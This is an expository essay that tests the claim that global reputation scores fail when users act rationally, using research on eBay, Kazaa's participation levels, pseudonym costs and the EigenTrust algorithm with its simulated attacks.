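# The limits of global reputation scores when users are neither simply good nor simply bad

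## What a global reputation score assumes about users

A reputation system is software that collects reports about how people have behaved and publishes a combined result that others can consult before dealing with them. The best-known early example is the Feedback Forum of eBay, the online auction site. After a sale, the buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 and add a line of comment, and eBay displayed the running total beside each user's screen name. Other companies built similar systems for shops, product reviewers and people who answer questions online. Engineers also designed them for peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers supply files or processing time to one another.

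Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000), in *Reputation Systems*, explained why strangers need reputation systems. Two people who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to behave well, since each can remember and retaliate. Strangers have no shared history and don't expect to meet again, so a seller who has been paid is tempted to keep the goods. A reputation system gives the seller a reason to deal honestly, because future buyers will read the current buyer's feedback. For this to work, users have to keep their identities long enough to care about later dealings, somebody has to collect and share the feedback, and readers have to act on it.

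### Private records and global scores

The simplest record is private. In the file-sharing program eMule, each user's copy keeps a history of past exchanges and gives priority to people from whom that user has already downloaded. Other users can't falsify this history because it doesn't include their reports. In a large network, though, it rarely includes the next person a user meets. If a network of 100,000 pairs users at random, someone with 100 past partners has about a one in a thousand chance of meeting one of them next.

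Trading relationships on eBay were almost as short-lived. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) studied 168,680 sales by 1,000 sellers between February and June 1999 and found that 89.0% of seller–buyer pairs traded only once. Most repeat sales took place within a few days of each other, as when a buyer purchases several items to save on postage.

A global reputation score is one number per user, computed from everyone's reports about that user and the same for every reader. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) divides the work of producing it into formulation (the formula and the reports that go into it), calculation (the algorithm that carries out the formula) and dissemination (how readers get the result). The formula matters most for what follows because it sets an upper bound on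 how well the system can resist manipulation. eBay subtracted negative ratings from positive ones, while other sites took an average.

### The argument of Kash, Friedman and Halpern

In *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012) make a one-paragraph sceptical argument about global reputation scores. It appears in their review of earlier work, before they propose using scrip, an artificial currency that users earn by serving others. They had published the argument in nearly the same words in a 2006 paper on file sharing.

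One argument is that designers of global scores implicitly treat every user as either good or bad, expect good users to follow the protocol, and expect bad users to be relatively few. The protocol is the behaviour a system prescribes, such as sharing files, serving requests and rating others honestly.

A global reputation score relies on three assumptions: users divide into good and bad, good users obey the protocol, and bad users are few. The first makes the score an estimate of a fixed trait, so past service is a sound guide to future service. The second makes good users' ratings truthful, and the third lets those ratings outweigh the false ones. Suppose a server gives satisfactory service a fraction *p* of the time, and a fraction *q* of its raters praise it regardless. The share of good ratings is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. For a poor server with *p* = 0.3, the share rises only to 0.335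 if 5% of its raters are dishonest. If half are, it rises to 0.65, and a reader would think the server tolerable.

Kash and colleagues instead consider rational users, who follow the protocol only when they gain more by following it than by departing from it. Suppose users can easily get the benefits of a good score without providing the service. While only a few people know the trick, rational users behave as good users do, and the designers' assumption that users are simply good or bad looks accurate. Kash and colleagues expect rational users to adopt the trick once it becomes widely known. The same people are then "bad" in the only sense relevant to the system, because they no longer follow the protocol.

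A global reputation score assumes that users are either good or bad, that good users obey the rules, and that bad users are few. The first two assumptions fail because a user's conduct depends on what the user knows and stands to gain. The third is unreliable because anyone who hears of a trick that works can use it. The only worked example is the file-sharing network Kazaa, where users could escape a poor rating by rejoining as new users.

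The argument applies only to systems that are easy to game, not to those where users would lose more by gaming than they gained. It is also a prediction about how people are likely to behave, so it needs to be checked against what they did.

### Knowing the trick and wanting the prize

The passage describes how knowledge of ways to game the system becomes widely available. It leaves out another way publicity can do damage, which is that people value a publicly displayed score and some will cheat to get it. *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, a companion paper by Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), gives an example. Contributors to SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, worked hard to climb its contributor rankings, and some returned fake results instead of doing the computations. They wanted a high rank even though it gave them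 no claim on anyone's service.

Users have more reason to manipulate a score when it earns them money. ENISA's *Reputation-based Systems*, a position paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, predicted that attacks would increase as online reputations grew more valuable.

The usual defences each address one danger or the other. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes many existing systems as vulnerable, protected only by secret algorithms, avoidance of high-stakes uses, or side information that exposes malicious users. Secrecy slows the spread of a trick, and avoiding high-stakes uses reduces what a manipulator can gain from it.

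The example of web search, where a page's position in the results works much like a reputation, suggests that secrecy alone does not prevent manipulation for long when the rewards are large. Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, noted that Google relied heavily on secrecy to stop site owners from tailoring their pages to its ranking, and that an industry had grown up to tailor them anyway.

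So evidence of cheating does not automatically support the 2012 argument. Kash, Friedman and Halpern predicted that departures from the protocol would multiply as news of a method spread. If the method was obvious all along, like praising one's own shop, and departures rise with the price of a high score, the evidence does not support that prediction. Many real cases will contain some of both, but it is worth asking which one the evidence shows in each case.

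### How many users are rational?

Resnick and colleagues remarked in 2000 that reputation systems should not work in theory, because nobody gains by rating, nobody should risk giving a negative rating, and sellers should learn to trick the system. Yet the systems seemed to perform reasonably well. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that eBay buyers left feedback after more than half of their purchases, though they had little to gain from it. It seems that many people will follow a protocol unpaid when it takes only a few keystrokes.

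Free riding, which means using what others provide while providing little or nothing, was the norm on Gnutella, an early file-sharing network. *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (Friedman, Halpern and Kash, 2006) cites measurements in which almost 70% of users shared no files and the top 1% of sharing computers supplied nearly half of all responses. If failing to share makes a user bad, a large majority of Gnutella users were bad.

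That top 1% is also awkward for the sorting. Its members did far more for others than others could ever do for them. Good users are supposed to sustain these systems, but Friedman and colleagues showed that enough such altruists can make reputation useless as an incentive. In their model, any given user can meet a request with probability 1%, the burden of serving is a tenth of the benefit of being served, and users value future benefits almost as highly as present ones. Once the network contains about 1,145 altruists who always serve when they can, the chance that none of them can meet a request is 0.99 to the power 1,145, or roughly one in 100,000. Other users then get nearly everything they request without serving, so a rational user does best never to serve. Friedman and colleagues concluded that adding a reputation system to such a network would not change rational users' behavior.

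### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Economists distinguish between adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection is the problem of telling apart users whose quality is fixed but hidden, as when the owner of a used car knows that the gearbox is failing and the buyer does not. Moral hazard is the problem of getting users to make an effort when they can choose, each time, how well to behave. For example, a removal firm that has been paid in advance can choose whether to wrap the china. Resnick and Zeckhauser expected a reputation system to deal with both problems, by keeping untrustworthy sellers out and giving the rest a reason to be trustworthy. Sorting users into good and bad deals only with adverse selection, whereas the rational user is a case of moral hazard.

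How well a score deters such a user depends on how many more rounds of dealing he expects. Ahmed and Hailes, in *Towards Understanding the Requirements and Limitations of Reputation-Based Systems*, criticize most designers for assuming that rational users will cooperate with a reputation scheme and for treating the computation of the right trust values as the remaining problem. In their model, the worst penalty for cheating is that others refuse to deal with the cheat. If *g* is the most he can gain by cheating once and *v* is his gain from an honest round, cheating is profitable whenever fewer than *g*/*v* rounds remain. A seller who can make twenty times his ordinary profit on a sale by cheating should do so once he expects fewer than twenty more sales, however good his record.

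A reader cannot always tell from a score that someone cheated. Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, built his analysis on the fact that a seller's effort does not fully determine the outcome. A seller who tries hard still produces a bad outcome with some probability α, because parcels get lost and buyers misread descriptions, and a seller who does not try produces one with a higher probability β. A reader therefore cannot tell from one bad rating whether the seller tried.

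An average of many ratings does not settle it either. If a seller makes an effort on a share *s* of sales, the expected share of bad ratings is *s*α + (1 − *s*)β, and the reader sees only the total. Let α and β differ from seller to seller, and very different people can arrive at the same 10%:

- A careless seller never makes an effort (*s* = 0), in a trade where one careless job in ten goes wrong (β = 0.1).
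- An unlucky seller always makes an effort (*s* = 1) but depends on a courier who loses one parcel in ten (α = 0.1).
- A seller who cheats when it pays serves nine customers perfectly and robs the tenth (*s* = 0.9, α = 0, β = 1).

A careless seller, an unlucky one and a cheat can all have 90% positive ratings. A buyer might accept the careless seller at a discount and ask the unlucky one to change couriers. The risk of buying from the cheat depends on the size of the order. Resnick and Zeckhauser suggested that sellers might handle small sales honestly, then use their reputations to cheat on expensive ones, and a plain total or average does not show which ratings came from cheap sales. Hoffman and colleagues point out that in peer-to-peer networks, an honest participant whose connection falters for a while may get a low reputation, and others may then refuse to serve it.

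A crude score can still motivate sellers, however. In the setting that Dellarocas studied, publishing only a seller's most recent rating is as efficient as publishing the entire history, if buyers value good quality highly enough relative to the seller's cost of effort. The seller makes an effort because a bad rating would lower later buyers' bids. But this is a market of pure moral hazard. Every seller is rational, everyone knows the sellers' costs, and the basic model assumes that buyers rate truthfully. Discarding the history does no harm here because buyers don't need it to learn what type of seller they face.

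### New names, false names and friends

The same mechanism is vulnerable if sellers can whitewash without penalty, meaning that they drop an identity with a bad record and return as newcomers. Dellarocas's remedy is to start every newcomer at the worst possible score, which makes the market somewhat less efficient.

In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many identities that look independent, as when a shopkeeper invents fifty satisfied customers. In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2007), Friedman, Resnick and Sami treat it as one of the main threats from strategic users, alongside whitewashing and careless or dishonest rating. In collusion, several users or identities cooperate to get higher scores than their real service earns, as when sellers agree to rate one another highly.

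These methods make it harder to test whether only a few users are bad. In the formula for a poor server's ratings, *q* is a share of raters, and a Sybil attacker can raise it as high as they like without any other user turning bad. Many false ratings may come from one attacker with a thousand accounts or from a thousand ordinary people who have learned that honesty doesn't benefit them. The score is the same in both cases, but only the second fits the prediction of Kash, Friedman and Halpern. Testing their argument on a real system requires finding out who departed from the protocol, how many did so, how they did it, and what a reader could still learn from the score afterwards.

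## Kazaa: newcomers' scores and users who return under a new name

Kazaa was a file-sharing program whose users copied music, films and software from one another's computers. When its owner, Sharman Networks, upgraded it in September 2002, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kazaa Being Upgraded by Sharman Networks* that people who rated files and offered material to others would download popular items faster than everyone else. Entertainment companies had been flooding the network with bogus copies of songs and films, and the ratings let the first person to download a file warn others.

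Each user now had a "participation level". Uploading raised it and downloading lowered it, according to *Setting up Directories for sharing and downloading*, a page from the help file of Kazaa Lite, an unofficial version of the program. Kash and colleagues describe the level as a ratio of uploads to downloads. A home computer can send only a few files at once, so requests waited in a queue, where those from users with higher levels went first. According to *Download Kazaa Lite 2.0*, published that autumn in the newsletter Infopackets, a new installation started at "medium" and the level sank over time if the user shared nothing.

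A new user had uploaded nothing, so a strict ratio would have put every newcomer at the back of every queue. Kazaa instead started newcomers at medium, which Kash and colleagues identify as the system's weakness. A user could download without sharing and, when the level fell, delete the record stored on the computer and rejoin as a newcomer at medium. Regaining that level under the old name would have required uploading files over a home connection.

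### Levels that users could invent

Kash and colleagues refer readers to Anagnostakis and Greenwald's *Exchange-based Incentive Mechanisms for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing* (2004) for a discussion of this failure, but Anagnostakis and Greenwald blame false reports of users' levels. Each copy of Kazaa calculated its own user's level from time spent online and the volumes uploaded and downloaded, then sent it to other copies. Users "can claim anything", Anagnostakis and Greenwald wrote, and software that made false claims was easy to find and widely used. They discuss new identities as a way for cheats to get round blacklists, and as a possible loophole in networks that give each new user some starting currency, but they do not connect new identities with Kazaa's level.

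Users also shared ways to fake their participation levels. The autumn 2002 issue of Infopackets mentioned Kazaa Lite Cheater, a program for raising the level, already at version 1.20. On 29 December the security site HITB, in *NEW Kazaa 2.0.2 Participation level hack!* (2002), announced another, which altered the running Kazaa program in memory and could keep the level from falling. *About KaZaA Lite & Peer-to-Peer*, the contents page of the Kazaa Lite help file, includes the question "Is there some sort of trick to increase my Participation Level?" and lists the cheating program among the client's tools. A contributor to *Programs to enhance Kazaa Lite?*, a thread on a forum for players of the computer game Civilization, explained that nobody needed the cheating program any more because newer versions of Kazaa Lite set the level to 1,000 automatically.

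Fixing one of these flaws would leave the other. If other people's computers had kept the records, a false claim of 1,000 would have failed, but a free rider could still have rejoined at medium. Starting newcomers at the bottom would have made rejoining pointless without stopping the false claim. The false claim was also more effective, since it brought the top rating rather than a middling one. It is quite possible that few people deleted their records, and neither Kash and colleagues nor Anagnostakis and Greenwald give a count. Researchers did measure whitewashing on another file-sharing network, Maze.

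Kazaa tests the argument against global reputation scores less directly than its use in that argument suggests, because users there did not report on each other's sharing. The spread of the cheating programs does fit the prediction that rational users will take up an easy trick once they hear of it. Honest users also had a reason to cheat. Suppose ten people are waiting for the same file and nine of them claim a level of 1,000. The tenth, who reports a true level of 100, goes last even after asking first. If all ten claim 1,000, the level has no effect on the order. A false claim of 1,000 therefore never puts a user further back in the queue.

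Under that prediction, users have to hear of a trick before they take it up, but the writers of Kazaa Lite made this one automatic. Someone who installed the program only to avoid Kazaa's advertisements announced a false level without deciding to cheat, and perhaps without knowing about it. It would be odd to call that person a "bad" user, though the effect on the queue was the same as if they had cheated deliberately.

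### Why free names rule out full cooperation

A false level works only where users keep their own scores, but whitewashing threatens even scores that others compute carefully, as long as new names are easy to get. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines how much cooperation a community can sustain when users can easily change names.

Their model has a large, fixed number of active members. In each round, members are paired at random, and both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. At the end of the round, a share *t* of the members leave and are replaced by the same number of newcomers, so a member stays for 1/*t* rounds on average. Everyone can look up the complete history of every name, but nobody can tell a genuine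 newcomer from an old member with a new name.

If names are permanent, a simple rule sustains full cooperation. Members defect on anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. A member who breaks the rule gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, so breaking it is not worthwhile unless the member is likely to have left by then. The rule still works if members occasionally make mistakes, such as hitting the wrong key.

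When names are free, a member can defect, collect a payoff of 2, and return in the next round under a new name to partners who cooperate with newcomers. Under a harsher rule, everyone defects forever once anybody has defected. Changing names does not avoid this punishment, so in theory the threat produces full cooperation, but a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. Suspending cooperation for only a few rounds does not help a large community either. If 10,000 members each make a mistake once in a thousand rounds, about ten mistakes happen per round, and the chance of a round with none is roughly one in 22,000, so the community would almost never leave the punishment phase.

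Friedman and Resnick found that a few malicious members, who enjoy seeing others suffer, do the same damage as mistakes. Even the smallest steady amount of misconduct makes it impossible to trust strangers fully, so having few bad users is not enough in this setting.

### Paying dues

The remaining option is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer always cooperates with an established member, who defects on the newcomer some of the time. Two established members cooperate with each other, and so do two newcomers. Everyone defects on a rule-breaker who keeps the same name, so the rule-breaker does best to return under a new name and pay dues again. Traders had already developed similar customs. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the one without a reputation had to mail a card first and hope to receive the other in return.

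An example shows how large the dues have to be. Suppose a tenth of the members leave after each round, and an established member with a cooperative partner earns 1 by cooperating and 2 by cheating. Suppose, more leniently than Friedman and Resnick do, that a cheat can repair the old name by cooperating in the next round while the partner defects, at a loss of 1. The cheat can instead return as a newcomer. The table gives the expected total over the two rounds, with the second weighted by 0.9 because a tenth of the members leave before it. Later rounds don't affect the comparison, because every remaining member is then in good standing whichever course they took.

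| How often established members defect on newcomers | Stay honest | Cheat, then repair the old name | Cheat, then take a new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.90 | 1.10 | 2.90 |
| 30% of the time | 1.93 | 1.10 | 2.41 |
| 58.5% of the time | 1.95 | 1.10 | 1.95 |
| Always | 1.99 | 1.10 | 1.28 |

In every row, returning under a new name beats repairing the old one. Even if established members always defect on newcomers, a newcomer may be lucky enough to meet another newcomer, whereas every partner defects on a marked name. Cheating stops being worthwhile when established members defect on newcomers with a probability of 58.5%. In general, this probability must be at least 1/((1 − *t*)(2 − *t*)).

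A milder punishment would persuade the cheat to keep the old name but would not deter cheating. At dues of 58.5%, a newcomer's first round is worth about −0.05. A cheat would do better to repair the old name if partners defected on it less than about 53% of the time, and at that rate cheating leaves a user better off than honesty does. No punishment of an old name can hurt more than starting again, because the offender can always start again. On Kazaa, where starting again restored a medium rating, a user with a low level had little reason to fear losing it.

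Each time an established member defects on a newcomer, the member gains 1 and the newcomer loses 2, so the pair is worse off by 1. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − *t*/(2 − *t*), which is about 0.95 in the example, 0.995 if 1% of members leave each round, and 0.86 if 25% do. An average member loses only about half a unit over a lifetime, but the loss comes at the start, and the member may recover part of it later at the expense of the next newcomers. The first round has a negative expected value, so someone who knew they would visit only once would do better to stay away.

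Cheating and returning under a new name is worthwhile unless newcomers on average do worse than established members by enough to cancel the gain from one defection. The community loses least if established members create this gap by defecting on newcomers, because part of each newcomer's loss goes to somebody else. It would lose more if newcomers dealt only in low stakes until they had a record. Established members could spare some newcomers by cooperating with them after a round in which nobody misbehaved, but large communities almost never have such a round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better than defecting on newcomers in a large community where mistakes happen.

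In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2006) used a different model, in which users vary in how willing they are to contribute. They found that penalising all newcomers works under many conditions and seriously harms performance only when turnover is high. This agrees with the formula, in which the loss grows with *t*.

Suspicion affects a group in ways that a payoff table leaves out. Friedman and Resnick retell a newspaper story about an online support group for parents of premature babies, with some 400 members. After a girl who said she was 15 deceived the group for months, many parents stopped posting. The group also began to check that members really had premature babies, which put off some newcomers.

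The theorem makes the strong assumptions that histories are complete and accurate, so nobody can praise a friend falsely or invent a complaint, and that members do not know when they will leave, so nobody cheats on the way out. Relaxing either would make cooperation harder. Kash and colleagues object to the random pairing, because many people in a file-sharing network can usually meet a request, and a newcomer whom one user turns away can ask another. They add that it is unclear what defection would mean for the person who asks for the file. The objection affects the exact size of the dues in a real network, but a free rider still gains from a new name wherever newcomers are treated better than users with bad records.

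### Who pays for deterrence

The simplest remedy is to charge the dues as an entry fee. If the operator shares the fees equally among the members, none of the value of cooperation is lost, but people may stay on just to collect the payments, and those who expect a short stay will not recover their fee. If the operator keeps the money, the same fee hurts some people more than others. Friedman and Resnick imagine a community of poor members and wealthy members, who care a hundredth as much about money. With a tenth of members leaving each round, full cooperation is worth 10 to each over an average stay. To cancel a gain of 1 from cheating, the fee would have to exceed 111, because a wealthy cheat feels only a hundredth of it and may leave before having to pay again. No poor member would pay more than 10. A fee of 10 would let the poor in but offset only about a tenth of the wealthy cheat's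 gain. Fees therefore shut out the poor first, along with people who only want to look around, and may still fail to deter the rich.

Permanent names avoid that problem. Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary issue each person one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each social arena, such as a group of auctions or support forums. People could still join under ordinary names, but members would refuse to cooperate with them, so everyone would have a reason to take the permanent one. The intermediary need not learn who uses which name. Friedman and Resnick compare this to sealing a letter in an envelope with carbon paper. The applicant writes the chosen name on the letter and signs the outside of the envelope. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the letter. The applicant then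 shows the letter to other members as proof. Encryption software can do the same thing.

Full cooperation is then possible again, regardless of members' wealth. But applicants must sign with a credential that proves their legal identity, which excludes people who lack one or do not trust the intermediary. Someone who can borrow relatives' credentials can still collect several names. The operator also has to decide how widely a name should apply. A name that applies widely makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also links activities that people have good reason to keep apart, such as a drinker's posts in a recovery group and their sales on an auction site.

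Many networks will not accept either barrier. Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, note that easily created identities help a network grow because new users can join with little effort. They see some hope in a policy of admitting strangers but adjusting how much to trust them based on how previous strangers behaved.

In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated such a policy. A user helps a stranger with a probability equal to the services that recent strangers have provided, divided by the services they have consumed. If recent strangers have provided two services and consumed eight, the next one gets help a quarter of the time. To imitate file sharing, receiving a file adds 7 to a user's payoff and sending one subtracts 1. Only the sender decides whether to cooperate, which answers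 part of the objection to the random pairing of equals. By default, a third of the users always helped, a third never did, and a third helped others according to how much those others had given. Users tended to switch to whichever strategy had the higher payoff. Those who never helped took a new name after every transaction.

When the reciprocating users always helped strangers, cooperation collapsed. Always refusing strangers worked if users could see everyone's history, but it failed if each user knew only their own past dealings, because two well-meaning strangers refused each other at the start and never began to cooperate. EigenTrust, a method for scoring peers, reserves a share of downloads for unknown peers for much the same reason. The adaptive policy worked with either kind of history and did slightly worse than always refusing strangers only when about a tenth of the users left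 after every round.

This does not contradict Friedman and Resnick's theorem. In the simulation, free riders gave up because whitewashing no longer benefited them. Strangers were then mostly honest and received help again. But if a community helps every stranger, a rational member gains by defecting and returning under a new name, and the theorem concerns members who will notice that. The simulated users learned from how well strategies had performed, and under the default settings none tried a different one at random, so whitewashing had little chance to return once it died out. Real users may rediscover it, and the policy toward strangers would then tighten again. That policy shuts out honest newcomers who arrive after a wave of abuse, because it treats them according to how earlier strangers behaved. A hostile group could cause this by sending in enough free riders under new names.

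## EigenTrust: a trust score tested on good and malicious peers

Kazaa users could fake their levels because each copy of the program calculated and announced its own. In 2003 *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina of Stanford University, proposed a score that other users' computers calculate from other users' reports. The aim was to keep bogus files out of file-sharing networks. EigenTrust scores peers, meaning the users and their computers, rather than files, because a malicious peer can produce a virtually unlimited supply of bogus files.

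The EigenTrust simulations contain good peers and malicious peers, and no peer moves from one group to the other. They are a clear example of the sorting that Kash, Friedman and Halpern object to. They also show how much a global score can do when the sorting is correct.

### From separate ratings to one score

After each download, a peer rates the source +1 if the file was good and −1 if it was bogus or the transfer broke off. Peer *i*'s local trust in peer *j*, written *s*ᵢⱼ, is the sum of these ratings. If the system simply added up everyone's local trust, a malicious peer could claim a million good downloads from a friend. Kamvar and colleagues therefore replace negative totals with zero and divide each peer's totals by their sum:

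*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0)

Every peer now has one unit of trust to divide among the others, whatever totals it reports. A peer with totals of 6, 2 and −5 for three others gives them 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

This gives a peer that supplied five bogus files the same 0 as a peer that *i* has never met. Subtracting bad transactions from good ones also hides how many of each there were. *EigenTrust++* (2012), in which Fan, Liu and colleagues propose a sturdier version, points out that 10,000 good and 9,980 bad transactions leave the same total as 20 good ones and none bad.

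To learn about peers it has never dealt with, a peer can ask those it trusts and weight their opinions by how much it trusts them. It can then ask the peers that those peers trust, and so on. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by assuming that peers who supply genuine files are also likely to report their local trust honestly. If the process continues long enough, the result no longer depends on which peer started it, so it is a global score. They also describe a peer's score as the share of time a visitor would spend there while moving through the network, choosing each next peer at random in proportion to how much the current peer trusts it. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, uses the same idea with links in place of ratings.

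The full method adds pre-trusted peers, whom the designers declare trustworthy in advance. Kamvar and colleagues suggest the designers themselves and the first few users, who have little reason to destroy a network they built. The scores *t* are those that satisfy

*t* = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ *t* + *a* *p*

*C* is the table of all the *c*ᵢⱼ, and multiplying by its transpose *C*ᵀ passes each peer's score on to the peers it trusts. The list *p* divides one unit of trust equally among the pre-trusted peers, and *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. At each step, the wandering visitor follows a local rating with probability 1 − *a* and jumps to a pre-trusted peer with probability *a*. A peer that trusts nobody passes its whole unit of trust to the pre-trusted peers. The peers find the scores by starting from *p* and applying the formula repeatedly. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled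 in fewer than ten rounds.

### Why trust needs a starting point

A network of four peers shows what the constant *a* does. P is pre-trusted and has received good files only from G, an honest user, so P gives G all its trust. G has received equally good service from P and M1, so it splits its trust between them. M1 and M2 are colluders who rate only each other.

Suppose first that *a* = 0 and P starts with all the trust. After one round G holds it all, and after two rounds P and M1 hold half each. Trust that reaches M1 can only move to M2 and back, because neither colluder rates anyone else. Every two rounds, half of the trust that P and G still hold moves to M1, so after twenty rounds the colluders hold 99.9%.

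With *a* = 0.2, a fifth of all trust returns to P in each round. If each peer's name stands for its score, the formula becomes P = 0.2 + 0.4 G, G = 0.8 P, M1 = 0.4 G + 0.8 M2 and M2 = 0.8 M1. The table gives the solution and the result for a larger *a*.

| Constant *a* | P | G | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | all trust, passing back and forth | with M1 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
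| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The pre-trusted peer prevents a takeover, but M1 still outranks the honest G when *a* = 0.2. In each round, a group that rates only its own members keeps a share 1 − *a* of its trust and adds whatever outsiders give it, so its total settles at the outside contribution divided by *a*. G passes 0.094 to M1 in each round, so the colluders' combined score is 0.094 / 0.2 = 0.47.

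A larger *a* lowers colluders' scores more. It also lowers the scores of honest peers who are far from the pre-trusted peers, because trust is multiplied by 1 − *a* with each recommendation it passes through. After three recommendations, about half of it is left if *a* = 0.2 and an eighth if *a* = 0.5.

### The simulated network

Kamvar and colleagues' standard network has 60 good peers, 3 pre-trusted peers and 42 malicious peers (40% of the total). The malicious peers have an advantage because they connect to the ten best-connected peers and answer a large share of popular requests. Good peers upload a bogus file 5% of the time, but only by mistake, for example because they mislabelled a song.

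A user offered a file by several peers picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. A tenth of the choices go to peers with a score of zero, so that newcomers can earn some trust. Kamvar and colleagues also tried always choosing the highest scorer, in a network of 20 good peers. In each run, one peer was on course to serve nearly every request it could answer. It was a different peer each time, so an early lead seems to have mattered more than better service. With proportional choice, that peer supplied 8% of downloads.

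### Six attacks

In the simplest attack, each malicious peer works alone. It uploads only bogus files and gives high ratings to any other peer that does the same. Kamvar and colleagues raised the malicious share from 0 to 70% in steps of ten. With the score in use, about 10% of downloads were bogus, mostly because good peers made mistakes or shared files they had not checked.

The malicious peers then colluded from the start, each giving all its trust to the next in a ring. Users in the simulation kept trying until they got a good copy. When 40% of peers were malicious, about 87% of downloads were bogus without the score and about 10% with it. Kamvar and colleagues credit the pre-trusted peers for this result, because without them collusion raised the malicious peers' scores considerably.

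Malicious peers did better by camouflaging themselves with some genuine uploads. In a network of 53 good peers, 3 of them pre-trusted, and 20 malicious ones, bogus downloads peaked at 28% when half of the malicious peers' files were genuine. Such peers keep some trust partly because EigenTrust replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose a malicious peer sends one file each to ten users, and five of the files are bogus. Five users record +1 and five record −1, but only the five favourable totals count towards the peer's reputation.

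Kamvar and colleagues argue that camouflage works against attackers who want to keep genuine files off the network, because they have to supply such files themselves. Once more than a fifth of their uploads are genuine, each further increase adds more genuine uploads than bogus ones. That would discourage a record company that floods a network with decoys, but not someone who doesn't mind sharing files and wants a good score for other reasons.

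Malicious peers did more damage for the same effort when they divided the work. Some acted as spies: they uploaded only genuine files, earned trust from good peers, and gave all their own trust to partners who uploaded only bogus files. For about 500 genuine uploads, this led to around 5,000 bogus downloads, twice as many as camouflage did. Users have no reason to rate a spy badly, since every file it sends is good. The attack works because EigenTrust assumes that peers who upload honestly also rate honestly.

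Kamvar and colleagues discuss two more attacks without simulating them. One is a version of the Sybil attack, in which each of thousands of false peers serves one bogus file and is then replaced by a new identity. The false peers don't need a reputation, because the system sends a tenth of downloads to peers with a score of zero to give newcomers a start. They also crowd out real newcomers. If 1,000 false peers and ten real newcomers offer files equally often, the real newcomers get about 1% of those downloads. Kamvar and colleagues propose making new identities harder to create, for example by requiring the applicant to read distorted text from an image.

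In the last attack, a peer sends a virus in every hundredth upload and a genuine file the rest of the time. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not address this case. Over 100 uploads, the virus sender earns 99 − 1 = 98 points, while a good peer with the standard 5% error rate earns 95 − 5 = 90. If both serve the same users equally often, those users will trust the virus sender slightly more. Kamvar and colleagues thought this limitation acceptable because people mostly shared music and video at the time, not programs that could damage a computer.

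### How many bad users the method can bear

Kash and colleagues say that designers of global scores expect bad users to be few. The EigenTrust experiments don't literally fit that description, since the score still worked when 70% of peers were malicious. It worked because trust enters through the pre-trusted peers, so even a large number of malicious peers gains little unless some good peers trust them.

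In the same experiments, good peers rate honestly. Fan and colleagues repeated the simulations with good peers who supplied genuine files but sometimes rated dishonestly, perhaps out of jealousy. With honest ratings, their results nearly matched the original paper's. As the rate of dishonest ratings rose from 10% to 40%, bogus downloads increased quickly. At 40%, with malicious peers making up between 10% and 30% of the network, users received more bogus files than if they had chosen at random.

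Another limit comes from how the network calculates scores. No peer computes its own. The system converts each peer's identifier into several positions in a shared address space, and the peers responsible for those positions, called its score managers, each calculate its score. A peer that looks up the score takes the majority answer. Peers can't choose whose scores they manage, but Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a collective of more than 40% of the network could influence the results. They tested networks with 50%, 60% and 70% malicious peers, but they assumed that score managers compute correctly, so those tests don't cover this danger.

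The vote may be unreliable if there are few managers, even when one collective makes up only 40% of peers. Kamvar and colleagues illustrate the scheme with three managers. If the system picks them at random, the collective controls at least two with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%.

In the simulations, a high score also brought a peer only more upload requests, so a rational user would have no reason to want one. Kamvar and colleagues suggest giving high scorers faster downloads. That would encourage people to share files and to delete bogus ones they had downloaded by accident, but it would also give ordinary users a reason to collude. M1 and M2 could then be two friends who have noticed that rating only each other speeds up their downloads. The simulated good peers would never do this because their behaviour is fixed in advance. Real users had points to gain on the Maze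 network, and researchers later ran EigenTrust on its logs.

### Why a symmetric score cannot resist false identities

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved, in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, that a large class of formulas needs something like the pre-trusted peers, so switching to another formula in that class would not remove this apparent weakness.

Loiseau's (2016) university lecture slides, *Incentives in online systems II*, define a reputation function as one that turns a network of ratings into a score for every user. The function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on users' names. An attacker may split into several identities, divide the ratings received from others among them, and have them rate one another in any way. The function is Sybil-proof in terms of rank if this never lets one of the attacker's identities catch up with someone who used to outrank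 the attacker. Loiseau presents a theorem that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof in terms of rank, except a trivial one that ranks all users equally.

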